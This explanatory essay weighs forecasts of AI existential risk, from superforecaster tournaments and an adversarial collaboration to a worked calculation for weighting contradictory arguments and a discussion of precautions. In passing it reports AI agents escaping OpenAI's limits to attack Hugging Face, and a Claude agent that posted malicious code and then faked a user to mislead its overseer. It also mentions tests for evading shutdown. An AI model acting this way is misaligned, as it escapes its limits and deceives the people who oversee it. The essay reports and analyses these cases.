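The 2022 tournament defined its outcomes more carefully, and its participants had months to argue. The superforecasters' final estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still about an eighth of the experts'. Their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, though one had started above 20% and at least one gave exactly zero, perhaps by rounding.

The superforecasters were less worried partly because they expected slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. When the organisers asked them to assume that it would, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to at least 1.5%. They badly underestimated AI's progress in the following three years, which is a good reason to move towards the higher figure. But it is still only half the experts' estimate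 without that assumption, so expectations about the speed of progress explain only some of the disagreement.

A forecaster's good record may not help settle questions about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

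The test was weak because the participants were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, which makes it hard to find out what good forecasters believe. Because nobody could score answers about 2100, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, and those who did this best gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. That shows they understood their colleagues, and perhaps that they forecast well in general, but their colleagues could all be wrong.

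Skilled forecasters outside the tournament have disagreed with it. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at 25% by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics for eight weeks. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population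 below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics.

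The concerned and sceptical groups both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

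The gap almost closed when the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over a thousand years, including AI halving the population or making human life miserable. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who quotes the sceptics' 0.12% as proof that AI is safe has therefore misread them.

The two sides also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No forecast about 2030 could do much to settle that difference. The best one the groups found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them on average. It was about whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body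 would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape fell short of what METR would have to find, but it was a demonstration, the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for instead of theory. A listener who relies on the sceptics' 0.12% estimate should remember that it dates from 2023 and that they had said what would change it.

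The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them overstates the disagreement among experts in general. The study's more useful result is that two informed groups can understand each other fully and still give risk estimates more than a hundredfold apart. A listener cannot expect another debate to settle the question, and has to decide how much to believe each side's argument.

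### Putting weights on the arguments

Suppose a listener has heard one argument that implies a 99% chance of disaster and another that implies 0.01%. She extends the soundness formula that Ord and colleagues used for particle colliders from one argument to two. She gives each argument a 0.3 chance of being sound, which leaves a 0.4 chance that neither is. If neither is sound, she would put the chance of disaster at 10%.

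0.3 × 99% + 0.3 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 10% = 33.7%

A more sceptical listener gives the alarming argument a weight of 0.05 and the reassuring one 0.5, which leaves 0.45 for neither argument. Her estimate is about 9.5%. The sum is meaningful only if all the figures refer to the same outcome over the same period.

| Weight on 99% | Weight on 0.01% | Weight on neither | Fallback | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
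| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1% | 5.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1% | 1.1% |

The answer depends mostly on the weights. Cutting the alarming argument's conclusion from 99% to 90% lowers the first listener's answer by less than three percentage points, and raising the reassuring one from 0.01% to 1% adds 0.3 of a point. The reassuring argument contributes almost nothing to the total, so its weight matters mainly because it leaves less for the other two possibilities.

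The weights given to two arguments with contradictory conclusions cannot add up to more than one, because the arguments cannot both be sound. Someone who is 70% convinced by one book and then 60% convinced by the opposing one has assigned 130% in total. Tetlock's foxes made the same mistake with vivid scenarios. It helps to first estimate how likely it is that both books are wrong, and then divide only the remainder between them.

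The calculation also shows how much confidence an extreme estimate requires. To end up at 0.12%, a listener can give the 99% argument a weight of no more than about 1 in 800, even if she otherwise thinks the risk is zero. To end up at 95%, she must give it a weight of more than 0.95 if she otherwise thinks the risk is 10%. Few disputed arguments about the future justify that much confidence either way.

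### Who gains from which claim

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Huang suggests that some of the warnings help the cybersecurity industry win business. Huang himself sells chips to the companies that a slowdown would hurt, and LeCun runs an AI company. A book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably sells better than it would under a less certain title, and people who campaign for a ban need the public to see the danger as an emergency.

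Some incentives push experts to understate the risk. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

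Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but sincere people can be wrong. He worked among colleagues who shared his fears and read the same arguments, so several warnings from one company are not independent evidence. Employees see models before the public does, which gives their views some extra weight on what AI can do, and less on whether it would turn on people.

Knowing someone's motive doesn't tell us whether they are right, because most of these people would have the same motive either way, but it can show how little their statement adds. Suppose Huang would dismiss the risk 95% of the time if it were small and 90% of the time if it were large. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so his dismissal should lower a listener's probability that the risk is large from 10% to about 9.5%. She would be wrong to raise her estimate because a chip seller had denied the danger.

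By the same test, Christiano's warning deserves more weight than Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy would presumably say "nearly certain" in any year. Semafor describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so something prompted his alarm in 2026. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one cause was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. He was already worried, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier estimate of 46%, but he now expects the danger much sooner. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, which a company hoping to impress investors would be unlikely to ask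 for.

Huang also complains that the pessimists' track record is "horrible", and he is partly right. People who predicted disaster by a date that has since passed should lose credibility. But a record of predictions that the world will end can never include a correct one, because nobody would be left to record it. Most of the estimates above also have either no deadline or one that hasn't passed.

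### Objections from both sides

Someone who finds the case for disaster convincing can object that it shouldn't be discounted because it is a deduction, like the prediction of an eclipse, whereas Tetlock's experts were guessing about elections. On this view, an AI far more capable than people will get what it pursues, nobody knows how to make it pursue what people want, and so people lose. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton's remark that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". It also recounts Christiano's example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a second agent, posing as a user, to persuade the human in charge that the code was reasonable.

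The best point in favor of confident predictions of AI disaster is about the fallback, the probability a listener uses if the argument fails. A particle collider is almost certainly still safe if the argument for its safety fails, but when an argument for AI disaster fails in some detail, such as the date or the method, much of the danger remains. A listener who accepts this might use a fallback of 50% instead of 10%. If she gives the argument a weight of 0.6 and the fallback a weight of 0.4, her estimate of the risk is then 79%.

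That is a reason to choose the fallback carefully, but it does not make the argument as secure as astronomy. Eclipse predictions have survived thousands of checks that could have exposed an error, while the argument about superintelligence has never been tested on one. The argument also has several steps, and if five steps are each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Examples such as the Claude agent support the step about goals, but they come from current systems, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged incapable of escaping human control.

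People who call the risk speculative have a different objection to the weights. If any frightening story gets a weight of 0.05, anyone can produce a 5% risk estimate by inventing one. They add that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so the fallback estimate should be close to zero. But lowering it from 10% to 0.01% barely helps them, because a weight of 0.05 on the alarming argument still produces 5%, so they have to challenge the argument itself.

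Skeptics can argue for a lower weight on AI risk, and the adversarial collaboration shows on which points. They might argue that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI, or that society would respond in time, and each such point lowers the weight. An invented story deserves far less than 0.05 because nobody with relevant knowledge believes it after examining it, whereas some knowledgeable people who have examined AI risk now believe the risk is real. The objection that a 10% estimate has no scientific basis applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%.

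### Acting without certainty

Hinton replied to Huang that a person told of a 10% chance of a bus crashing would not get on it. The comparison works because people lose so little by staying off a bus. Giving up AI would mean losing a great deal, so the case for a precaution depends on what people would lose by taking it and how much risk it removes.

If we treat an existential catastrophe, for simplicity, as the death of eight billion people, the sceptics' 0.12% estimate is equivalent to about 10 million expected deaths and the concerned group's 20% to 1.6 billion. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save about a million lives on the sceptics' estimate, roughly as many as die on the world's roads in a year, and 160 million on the concerned group's. Both groups should therefore want precautions with few drawbacks, but they could reasonably disagree about a measure such as a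 ban lasting decades. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy. That is true except for precautions that are justified at 25% but not at 1%.

The arithmetic assumes that the precaution works, which is often the more doubtful part. Christiano thinks companies must fix their security before slowing down, because an adversary could otherwise steal their models and race ahead. He expects the fixes to take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view that work on better algorithms should stop in the meantime. If he has overestimated the danger, the industry would lose perhaps a year of progress but have better security. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still support his proposal, and someone who puts it at 20% could oppose it, depending on how much they value that year and whether they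 think rivals would wait.

Some precautions would also make the dispute easier to judge. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists who want a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and to log each containment failure. Sceptics and campaigners could then forecast the number and seriousness of failures over the next year, and their forecasts would get Brier scores when the year ended. These forecasts would be much closer to the subject of their disagreement than forecasts about a mathematics medal.
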